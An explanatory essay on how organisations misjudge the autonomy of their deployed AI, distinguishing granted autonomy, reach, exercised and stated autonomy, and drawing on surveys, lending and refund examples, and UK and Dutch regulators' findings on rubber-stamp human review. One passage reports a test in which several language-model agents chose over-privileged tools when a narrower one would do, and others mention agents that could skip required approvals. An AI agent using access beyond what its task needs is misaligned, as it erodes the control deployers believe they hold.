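# Why organisations misjudge how much autonomy their deployed AI has

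## What an AI system's autonomy is, and what it means to misjudge it

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which it decides or acts without a person. Organisations have reason to know how autonomous their systems are, because autonomy affects who is responsible for a mistake, how many staff a process needs and, under some laws, the rights of the people concerned. They can still misjudge it. A council may believe that caseworkers decide who receives a benefit when in effect software does, or a company may believe that software reads its invoices when contractors abroad are typing them in.

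An AI system's *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, take the term from the EU's AI Act, which distinguishes the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority, from the provider, who develops it or puts it on the market. A hospital that buys a triage tool is only a deployer, while an AI laboratory whose engineers use its own model is both deployer and provider.

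Some of these systems are *decision systems*, which produce scores or recommendations, such as credit scores, fraud alerts and rankings of job applicants. Others are *agents*, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Each such action is a *tool call*. The main question about a decision system is whether anybody examined its recommendation, and for an agent it also matters what the agent could have accessed or changed.

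### Four quantities under one name

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. The managers have authorised it to pay refunds of up to £50 without asking anyone, and that is its *granted autonomy*. Its password for the payment system would also let it refund any sum and edit customer accounts. This is its *reach*, everything it can technically touch or change, authorised or not. Last month it paid 4,000 refunds, and staff properly examined 300 of them before the money left. The other 3,700 are its *exercised autonomy*, what it decided or did without a person shaping the result. The shop's register of AI systems lists the agent as a tool that drafts refunds for staff to approve. This is its *stated autonomy*, what the organisation says or believes about the agent's autonomy.

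All four differ from *capability*, which is what the system can do when tested, and from *reliability*, which is how often it gets things right. The shop's agent might be able to settle a complicated warranty dispute but never be given one. If it pays the wrong amount on one refund in fifty, that error rate doesn't show how many refunds a person checked.

Writers on AI agents have argued most strongly that autonomy is distinct from capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from an operator who does the planning and asks the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant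 and approver, to an observer who can only read the logs and switch the agent off. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose a two-step assessment for their employer, ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, and that rating caps the autonomy they may allow. They then set the allowed level, which may be well below the cap, by asking how serious an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable.

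Most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) found no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy. But what a model is capable of can differ greatly from how autonomously it works in use. In early 2026 Anthropic compared a test result with its own usage data. The evaluation group METR had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's coding product, even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work was about 42 minutes. The company warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since the first measures how hard a task is for a human and the second measures elapsed time. Still, a deployer who assumed the test result described daily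 use would greatly overestimate how long the model works without interruption. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design.

Granted autonomy and reach are harder to keep apart, partly because the official vocabulary merges them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, defines an agent's "action-space" as the range of actions it has permission to take, and treats "authority" and "capabilities" as synonyms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action-space" to mean whatever the agent can reach. The two are the same if engineers have given an agent exactly the access its instructions allow. In the refund shop, the difference is every payment over £50. IMDA also warns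 of unauthorised actions, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires, which an agent can take only if its reach is wider than its grant. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for approving agent deployments, is stricter. It requires technical support, permission under law, contract and policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk, on the principle that none of these establishes the others.

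Whether a system exercises autonomy depends on whether a person shapes the result, and a person can be present without shaping it. Baum and Laux call a human a gate if the process produces no output without their input, and a switch if they can stop or redirect a process that would otherwise continue. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is still a gate but, on their account, not an overseer. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls this arrangement "quasi-automation".

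The opposite is *effective human involvement*, in which a person has the time, information and authority to change the outcome, and does so when it is wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) break a similar idea into four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct (which somebody too bored to pay attention may lack) and intentions that fit the role. The paper also describes "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work.

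Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different quantities. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes scoring an agent from the code that runs it, without running the agent. Inspecting the code can reveal a good deal about what the agent could do and where the program pauses for a person. Feng and colleagues object that it does not capture how the user and the agent interact, and the code for an approval pause is indeed the same whether or not the approver reads the request.

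### The autonomy gap

The *autonomy gap* is the difference between stated autonomy and any of the other three, and it can run in either direction.

An organisation may underestimate how much its system decides on its own. For example, an insurer's managers might believe, and tell customers, that a claims handler approves every rejection. In practice, the handler receives the rejections in batches of 200 at the end of the day, with no documents attached, and approves each batch by pressing one button, without examining any of the decisions.

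An organisation may also overstate its AI's autonomy. Suppose a property company buys a service that reads leases automatically. The vendor's software fails on scanned pages, which make up most of the leases, and sends them to typists the vendor employs. Their work comes back through the same interface within the hour, so the property company believes it has automated the job. It may judge the software's accuracy by the typists' work, and it doesn't know that strangers are reading its tenants' details.

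Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, set out both directions in a two-by-two matrix of whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be. They call the false appearance of a human "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object, like the shutter click on a phone camera. One of their examples is a motor-vehicle office clerk who delivers a refusal but has no power to change it. They call the reverse, where a human is in the loop but appears not to be, "faux automation". For example, the expense-report app Expensify used human workers to transcribe handwritten receipts, and people in Colombia steered the Kiwibot, a delivery robot on the Berkeley campus, by sending it new instructions every five to ten seconds.

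Their matrix concerns how a system looks to the people who use it or are affected by its decisions. The robot's operator knew about the workers in Colombia and called the arrangement "parallel autonomy". Appearances can therefore mislead the public even when the organisation knows how its system works.

### Misjudging, misreporting and not knowing

People *misjudge* a system's autonomy when they believe something false about it, but they can *misreport* it while knowing the truth. Theranos, the blood-testing company, advertised a machine that could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood. As Brennan-Marquez and colleagues recount, technicians were doing the work behind the scenes on competitors' standard equipment. The machine exercised far less autonomy than the company claimed, but the people who staged the demonstrations knew this, so they had not misjudged it.

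The distinction between misjudging and misreporting is less clear in a large organisation, because its members do not all believe the same thing. The claims handler with the batch button knows what happens each evening. If the compliance director signs the public statement in good faith, it seems right to say that the insurer has misjudged its system, because the beliefs that matter most are those of the people who answer for the system and make decisions about it. But if the director has heard the handler's account and signs anyway, the insurer is misreporting. The statement is the same in both cases, so an outsider who finds a gap between it and what happens in practice cannot tell from the gap alone whether the insurer misjudged or misreported.

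Sometimes an organisation has no belief about its AI's autonomy, because nobody has counted, for example, how many files the reviewers open, and nobody has had to say. This ignorance becomes misjudgement when someone relies on a guess or on the answer to a different question. It is easy to make the second mistake. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents to one questionnaire ticked at least one action that their agent could execute, such as editing files or running commands. The item did not distinguish what the tool could do from what respondents used it to do, or establish how much they supervised it. A manager who concluded that 32 of 33 staff had agents working unattended would have misread answers that may concern only what the tools can do.

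A wrong forecast is also different from a misjudgment of current autonomy. A hospital may wrongly expect its diagnostic system to work unsupervised by next year and still know precisely how closely its doctors supervise it today. But forecasts do affect how people describe and govern current systems. Participants in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) described deployed healthcare systems as tightly constrained assistants, while vendors were presenting the same systems as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning. The paper uses the term "promissory governance" for rules that respond to anticipated abilities instead of current operation. A hospital misjudges its system's current autonomy if it designs its controls around the abilities in the vendor's brochure and believes the system on its wards already has them.

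### A lender with 10,000 applications

The definitions matter most when people cite different numbers that are all accurate. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 loan applications a month. A decision system recommends approval or rejection, and a person clicks "approve" or "reject" on every one. The reviewer opens the applicant's file in 2,500 cases and changes the system's recommendation in 100. One employee could say that a person signs off on 100% of applications, another that a person opens the file in 25%, and a third that a person changes the recommendation in 1%.

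The compliance officer reports that 0% of decisions are automated, because the policy requires a human click and all 10,000 applications have one. This figure correctly describes granted autonomy, since the lender has not authorised the system to decide anything alone. But it measures only whether the procedure was followed, and doesn't show what the person did before clicking.

An auditor with the file-access records estimates the system's exercised autonomy at roughly 75%, because 7,500 applications went through without the reviewer opening the file. The true share is lower if the reviewer judged some of those applications from a summary on the approval screen, and higher if the reviewer opened some of the other 2,500 files without reading them. If 75% is close to right, the lender greatly understates its system's autonomy, and this gap arose without anyone changing a permission.

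The *override rate* is the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers change or reject. If the rate is 1%, reviewers may have checked the other 99% and found nothing wrong, or they may not have looked. The rate alone therefore doesn't show that the process is 99% automated and the review a formality. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates reliance, which it defines as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation, from the difficulty that person may have in telling cases apart and forming accurate beliefs about them.

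To interpret the 1%, the lender would need to know how many recommendations were wrong, and its records do not include that. Here are three possibilities, all with exactly 100 changes:

| Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones the reviewer corrected | Right ones the reviewer overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

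The same 99% could occur with flawless review, review that misses nine errors in ten, or review that doubles the number of errors.

If all 100 changes came from opened files, the reviewer changed 4% of those files. If the reviewer picked the 2,500 files at random and every change was right, we would expect about 300 more wrong recommendations among the 7,500 unopened files, but there might be hardly any if the reviewer opened the files that looked doubtful. The lender would therefore learn more from asking how its reviewer chooses files than from calculating the override rate more precisely.

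Lending practice gives some reason not to treat a low override rate as a warning sign in itself. In a bulletin on credit-scoring models, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks in the United States, listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had seen, meaning that staff departed from the score too often. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that bulletin in April 2026, and the guidance that replaced it does not cover generative or agentic AI.

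There is also good evidence that human review of credit decisions can add something. *Second Opinions*, a study of human review of algorithmic loan pricing, found that reviewers' changes to interest rates predicted later default beyond the AI's own prediction, apparently because the reviewers were better at spotting hidden risk in borrowers. We can infer little from this about a lender whose reviewer leaves three-quarters of the files unopened.

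### Two hard cases

Suppose a reviewer reads every file carefully for a year and never changes a recommendation, because every one is right. By the definition of effective human involvement, the system did not exercise full autonomy, even though it would have produced the same decisions alone. The reviewer had the time, information and authority to change a wrong recommendation, and would have done so. Baum and Laux take a similar view of a monitor who watches and deliberately does not intervene. The monitor makes no causal difference to the particular output, but still certifies it and would have prevented a defective one.

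This stretches the word "shaping" somewhat, and it has the drawback that exercised autonomy now depends partly on what would have happened in cases that never arose. If every recommendation in a year is right, the careful reviewer's decisions look the same as those of someone who clicks without reading, except perhaps in the time spent. A wrong recommendation would reveal the difference, so in *seeded-error tests* the tester places known mistakes among real cases.

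The other hard case is an agent with a permission it never uses. Suppose its credentials would let it delete the customer database, but it has never deleted anything. Deletion is then within its reach but not part of its exercised autonomy. Whether deletion is part of its granted autonomy depends on what the organisation decided, and quite possibly nobody decided, since agents often work through access controls that engineers set up for people and other software. There is an autonomy gap if the organisation claims that the agent cannot delete records, but not if it claims only that the agent does not delete them.

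Unused permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed. The paper argues that such excess persists because its holders mostly never use it. An unused permission is not necessarily a misjudgement, since a deployer may know about it and accept it.

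With agents, however, past disuse of a permission is weak evidence that it will stay unused, because an agent chooses its tools afresh as tasks change. The same paper reports a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios. Six of them picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a tool with fewer privileges would have done the job.

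## What firms and workers say about their AI, and how far surveys can be trusted

Surveys about AI measure only how much autonomy people say their systems have. This is still useful, because managers decide on staffing and controls according to what they believe. An answer alone can't show that the respondent is mistaken, however. If 40% of managers say that someone approves every payment their agents make, we know how common that belief is, but we would have to check the payments to find out how often it is true.

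The average answer in a survey can match the average from usage records even if every respondent is wrong. Suppose one firm believes that software decides 20% of its cases when the true figure is 60%, and another firm of the same size believes 60% when the true figure is 20%. Beliefs and records would both average 40%. To show an autonomy gap, researchers therefore need to match each respondent's answers with records of the system they were describing, using a definition of autonomy that fits both. Two Anthropic studies have come closest to doing this, but neither fully meets these requirements.

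### Workers who describe AI as a collaborator

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals by text about how they use AI at work, including 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Anthropic sorts AI use into *augmentation*, where the AI works with a person on a task, and *automation*, where it performs the task directly. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. The company's most recent analysis of real Claude conversations had found a much more even split, with 47% augmentation, 49% automation and the rest unclassified.

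At face value, workers are underestimating how much they hand over to AI. Anthropic offers this as one possible explanation, and lists others in which nobody has misjudged anything. The interviewees came from crowdworking platforms (all had another main job), so they may differ from the people whose conversations Anthropic analysed. They may also have used several AI products, sharing work with one and handing it over to another. And the conversation records leave out what people do after the chat ends. If an analyst asks for a draft and then spends an hour rewriting it in a word processor, the record looks like automation, but the analyst is right to call it joint work.

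Anthropic's list leaves out a further difficulty, which is that the 65% is a share of people and the 47% is a share of conversations. Suppose 100 workers each have 20 conversations with Claude. Sixty-five of them have 12 collaborative conversations each, so they correctly say that AI's main role is augmentation. The other 35 have only 5 each. In total, 955 of the 2,000 conversations are collaborative, or just under 48%. That is close to the 47% in Anthropic's records, even though all 100 workers described their own use accurately.

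The interviewees and the company may also have drawn the line between automation and augmentation in different places. Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Index* report counts a conversation as automated if the user just gives an instruction, such as to translate a document, but also if the user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Someone who went back and forth over an email in this way could reasonably call it collaboration. The company's records also involve judgement, because Claude classifies the conversations. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as one of augmentation, but much office work must fall somewhere between the two.

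Newer records narrow the gap from 18 points to less than 15. Anthropic's next report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), used conversations from November 2025, closer in time to the interviews. Augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

The choice of records matters more than this shift does. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of business uses of its API, the interface through which companies build Claude into their own software, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. In an office where staff chat with Claude during the day and a program sends it invoices all night, the chat records would look evenly split and the API records heavily automated. An employee there who described AI as a collaborator would be right about the chats but might not know about the program.

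In the interviews, all 125 creative professionals mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work, but many then acknowledged that the AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas, and a musician admitted somewhat reluctantly that a plugin had most of the control. By the end of the conversation, these people had not misjudged their tools. But if a questionnaire had asked them only whether they use AI as an assistant or let it do the work, they might well have described the arrangement they wanted rather than the one they had. Anthropic similarly suggests that interview answers may reflect aspiration or a wish to give a socially acceptable account.

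Participants certainly faced pressure of that kind. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma that can come with using AI at work, and one fact-checker said they told nobody about their process. Participants also knew that an AI system was interviewing them about AI, which may have changed their answers in either direction. The comparison is weak evidence that workers understate automation. They plausibly do, but the example of the 100 workers shows that the figures would look much the same if nobody did.

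### A survey linked to its respondents' own sessions

Anthropic's June 2026 report avoids one large weakness of the interviews by linking people's answers to their own use of Claude. The company launched a survey in April, then sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent from mid-May to early June. The sessions came from its chat service and its agent products, Claude Code and Cowork. After Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions, about 9,700 respondents remained.

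Respondents estimated how many of their tasks at work AI *could* complete without any help, which is a belief about capability. A programmer might answer "nearly all" and still check every line. People who used Claude in more automated ways gave higher estimates. Anthropic suggests that they may have learned what AI can do by handing over whole tasks, or that people who already believed in its abilities were more willing to hand tasks over. Under either explanation, the estimates don't show whether respondents judge their own level of supervision accurately.

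The estimates also exceeded the share of each occupation's tasks that Anthropic had observed people doing with Claude. Workers were estimating what AI could do, whereas the records cover only what people have used one company's AI for, so the gap doesn't show that workers overstate AI's autonomy. Anthropic adds that not everybody does every task in their occupation and that the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more.

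The meaning of the answers shifted again in the press. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33% of respondents said AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and around 4% chose the top band. So 51% picked a band that starts at 30% or higher, but only 18% picked one wholly above half, and the share who meant "half or more" could be anywhere between those figures. An executive who read the headline as a description of current practice would have turned "AI could do a third of my tasks" into "AI does half the work".

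Anthropic could use the same method to test for a gap directly, by asking people what share of their sessions they hand over with little input and comparing each answer with the classification of that person's sessions. Twenty sessions is a small sample for judging an individual, though. If someone automates half of their sessions, the sample could easily show anywhere from 30% to 70% by chance. These errors would mostly average out across thousands of people, so the test could still detect a general tendency to understate or overstate how much they hand over.

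It would also show a tendency only among Claude's users. People in computing and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of respondents but account for 4% of US employment, and women were only 12% of the linked sample.

Workers may also have no single level of AI autonomy to report. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. If a writer who uses both products has to choose between "it helps me" and "it does it for me", either answer will be partly wrong.

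### What financial firms tell their regulators

Surveys of firms raise a different problem, because one person has to answer for many systems. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate financial services in the UK, have surveyed firms about AI four times. Unlike most organisations that run such surveys, they aren't selling anything to the respondents.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published in November 2024, reports answers from 118 firms. Some automated decision-making was involved in 55% of AI use cases, and 2% had fully autonomous decision-making. The semi-autonomous share is less clear. The text gives it as 24% "of those" with some automated decision-making, which taken literally means about 13% of all use cases, but the chart's caption refers to percentages of firms.

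The survey's definition of "semi-autonomous" matters more than this ambiguity. A system counted as semi-autonomous if it could make a range of decisions alone but its makers had *designed* it to involve human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. A firm can apply that definition by reading a design document. The system still fits the definition if the people meant to oversee the critical decisions approve them all unread.

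Among firms that were using AI or planned to, 34% claimed a complete understanding of the AI technologies in their operations, while 46% said they had only a partial understanding. The Bank of England attributes this partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, and a third of all use cases came from third parties. A firm can count a model's decisions without understanding how the model works, but it may not know which cases to count if it doesn't know when a supplier's product settles a case by itself and when it sends the case to a person.

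The newest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026 and included questions about agents. There were 196 responses, and 105 firms completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, meaning the agents could initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement.

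The earlier figure of 2% is a share of all AI use cases, and the later one is a share of firms with at least one broadly autonomous agent, so the match between them doesn't show that nothing changed in two years. The regulators also warned that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons between years.

The survey doesn't show that people make the decisions at the other 98% of firms. Agents that execute actions within predefined rules were in use at 46% of firms, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", which need human approval for certain actions. These categories grade how freely an agent may choose its actions, not how many it takes without a person involved. The refund shop's agent acts within predefined rules, so its managers could truthfully tell a regulator that they had no broadly autonomous agents, although nobody properly examined most of the agent's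 payments.

Of the firms surveyed, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. A firm that does neither has to answer questions about its AI from its policy or from what someone remembers. The 2% is therefore decent evidence of what British financial firms have authorised, but poor evidence of what their agents do. If it is wrong, it is probably too low, because the firms were answering their regulators and had some reason to appear cautious.

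The answers about particular activities are probably more reliable, because firms can tell much more easily whether an agent initiates payments than whether its autonomy is "broad". No more than 9% of firms were using agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Automated communication with customers was more common, at 16%, or 34% including planned deployments.

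### When the sponsor sells the remedy

A survey of the same industry a few months earlier seems to contradict the regulators. The Cloud Security Alliance's *2026 Industry Survey Report* (2026) found that 62% of financial organisations had deployed agents, 93% of those had granted them some form of autonomy, and 38% had granted conditional or high autonomy. The Alliance is a non-profit, but the report's sponsor, Anjuna Security, sells a platform for controlling AI agents. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, 340 IT and security professionals from around the world responded between 15 January and 1 March.

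Most of the difference between 38% and 2% arises because the two figures measure different things, although a sponsor like this does have an interest in hearing that agents are powerful and poorly controlled. The 38% is a share of organisations that have agents, and it includes conditional autonomy. The regulators' 2% is a share of all firms that completed the full survey, and it excludes conditional autonomy.

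| | Financial firms answering UK regulators | Security professionals in finance worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% | 62% |
| Conditional autonomy or more, as a share of all respondents | 22–24% | 24% |
| Conditional autonomy or more, as a share of those with agents | 28–30% | 38% |

The regulators' figures are ranges because a firm may have agents of both kinds. The two surveys nearly agree among all respondents and differ by around ten points among those with agents. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the surveys covered different countries and may have used "conditional" differently. Still, the sponsor can't have influenced the answers very much unless something else cancelled out the effect. The sponsor could more easily have influenced which number went into the summary. The 93% and the 38% come from the same respondents and differ only in how much autonomy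 an agent must have to be counted.

Sponsorship is a bigger concern with the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, which Token Security, an identity-security company, commissioned. The Alliance announced in April 2026 that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents running in their systems and that 65% had experienced an incident involving agents in the past year. If the first figure is right, most organisations understate their AI's autonomy by leaving whole agents out of their inventories. But respondents can't report agents they have no inkling of. "Unknown" could cover both agents that earlier inventories missed and respondents had since found, in which case they had corrected the mistake, and agents that respondents only guessed were there.

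A more recent survey, EY's first *Trust in Agentic AI* (2026), covered 1,754 senior leaders in business and government across many industries. EY, a professional-services firm that advises organisations on AI controls, conducted it with the research company Oxford Economics and released it in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% said they had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents, a combination EY calls an "agentic chain of control".

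At most 6% of the organisations can be in both groups, so at least 35% let agents make or approve material decisions without the full set of controls. This figure is less informative than it looks, because an organisation could fail EY's test by ignoring twenty agents that summarise meetings, even if it closely monitored the one that approves loans. A leader who says that agents make material decisions may also be right, in which case the organisation might have a serious problem with its controls, but it wouldn't have an autonomy gap.

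In an earlier survey of senior AI executives, published in September 2026, EY reported that organisations were deploying autonomous systems faster than their processes and controls could keep up, and called the result a "governance gap" (EY, 2026). If the executives said this themselves, they too were aware of the problem.

The 41% may be too high or too low. It is far above the 9% of British financial firms that expected to use agents even for things like payments and customer outcomes. Part of the difference must come from the wider range of industries, and part from the word "material", which one leader might apply only to acquisitions and another to a discount for a large customer. Leaders may also want their organisations to look advanced, vendors have their own reasons to exaggerate, and an agent that is allowed to decide may not be deciding anything. So the figure may well overstate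 how much autonomy agents exercise. But 94% of these leaders did not report full control coverage, and some of them may have agents making decisions they don't know about.

According to EY, 99% of surveyed organisations reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or remediation. The question was probably too broad to separate trivial corrections from serious failures, since nearly everyone gave the same answer. The result does suggest that very few of the leaders surveyed think their agents run without trouble.

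### Who could know the answer

All these surveys are limited by what their respondents can know. Senior leaders know, at best, what their organisation has authorised. Security staff can look up an agent's permissions, so they know more about what it can access. Claims handlers and programmers who use a system every day know how often anyone checks its output, but usually only for one team. The percentages from EY's leaders, the Alliance's security professionals and Anthropic's interviewees would therefore measure different things even if every answer were accurate.

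Survey answers are most credible when they make the respondent look bad. A bank has little reason to tell its regulator that it only partly understands its own AI unless this is true, and the half of firms that did not report ongoing monitoring could have looked better by saying they did it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of financial organisations, 20% of respondents reported a known AI-related security incident, and another 21% were unsure whether they had had one. A sponsor that sells monitoring has an interest in publishing that figure, but the security professionals who admitted they were unsure had nothing obvious to gain from doing so.

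These admissions suggest that many organisations lack the information to judge their systems' autonomy correctly. They don't show how many have judged it wrongly, or by how much. In most of the surveys, organisations and workers are more likely to understate than overstate what their AI does alone. The main exception is EY's 41%, which may be too high. None of the surveys tested whether people were doing work that the organisation believed it had automated.

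A survey could find misjudgements without access to usage records by asking several people in the same organisation about the same system. If the finance director says a person approves every payment, and the payments clerk says the agent sends the small ones itself, at least one of them is wrong.

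## What regulators and auditors found when they checked for human involvement

Regulators can demand records and compare an organisation's account of a process with what happened to particular people, which survey researchers mostly can't do. Most of this checking has happened under data protection law in Europe and the UK, where the rules for a decision depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

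### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally count. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, lists three exceptions: the organisation needs the automated decision for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

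*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes joint European guidelines under which an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Having an employee click on every result may therefore not be enough. The Dutch authority adds that reviewers should be able to weigh facts the algorithm lacks. For example, software might flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, when a reviewer would see that the worker had been at the dentist. If reviewers cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. The final guidance, published in July 2025, still requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful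 human intervention*.

Some of the Dutch examples involve pressures that wouldn't appear on a diagram of the process. An intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to find for the policyholder too often. An interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but begins to doubt this because the software gave the applicant a 9. In both cases a person reads the file and has formal authority to disagree. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that reviewers have their own biases, so it doesn't assume that more human discretion is always better.

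The UK had the same Article 22 until February 2026. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, new provisions then replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. They define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out what it thinks this means in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

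- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because it happens long before any particular case arises. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls in a checklist for the oversight procedure to be reassessed whenever the system is updated, because a change in the system's logic can make the reviewers' training obsolete.

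Under the ICO's approach, the lender with 10,000 applications could not use the 2,500 files its reviewer opened to defend the other 7,500 decisions. It would have to show that the summary on the approval screen gave the reviewer enough information to judge those applications, and that the reviewer did judge them. Otherwise those 7,500 decisions would legally count as solely automated, even though a person clicked on every one.

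The legal category of solely automated decisions still leaves out some of what software does without human involvement. The ICO doesn't count it as a decision when software applies a fixed rule that a person set in advance, such as rejecting applicants who lack the right to work in the UK. Choices with minor effects, such as which film to recommend, also fall outside the provisions. An organisation can therefore truthfully tell a regulator that it makes no solely automated decisions covered by the provisions, even though its software does a great deal unattended.

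### Employers who thought their software only advised

The most direct evidence that organisations are mistaken about how much autonomy their AI has comes from the ICO's work on recruitment. For its report *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, most of them thought their tools supported decisions that people made, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

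The tools typically scored candidates on written answers, tests or video interviews. Employers told the ICO that they required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and manually select who went through. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although successful candidates in the same round may have had a proper human assessment.

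Companies buy AI recruitment tools in large part to save time. ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each application would need 500 hours, or more than twelve full working weeks.

The ICO's evidence isn't enough to estimate how common the mistake is. The regulator gives no count. It describes the mistake as affecting "most" employers in one chapter and "many" in the executive summary, but says in the key findings only that "some may" have assessed their tools wrongly. The ICO stresses that it did not carry out an audit or investigation. It frequently saw evidence that managers were *unlikely* to review lower-scoring candidates, which is weaker evidence than a log of the applications they opened. The employers also volunteered, and those with something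 to hide may have declined to take part, so the problem could be worse among employers more widely.

It is also unclear what the employers were wrong about. One might believe that its managers read every application when they don't, and so misjudge how much the software decides. Another might know that managers barely look at the reds but misunderstand the rules and think that a human click is enough in law. The ICO says its guidance has long been clear that a rubber stamp doesn't count as human involvement, but its overview, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, describes automated decisions as those made "without any human involvement", which could easily mislead someone who read no further.

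I think the ICO's findings include errors of both kinds.

Employers cited the instructions they had given managers, but they could not consistently show how they had kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. At least some employers apparently treated the instructions as evidence that managers followed them.

Employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they had not told candidates about them or put in place the specific safeguards the law requires. The ICO found that many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision.

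These findings also cast doubt on official statistics. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% of large firms. It notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. But most of the recruiters had applied that label wrongly. The assessment also cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs. An organisation whose managers glance at the red candidates before rejecting them could truthfully say the same.

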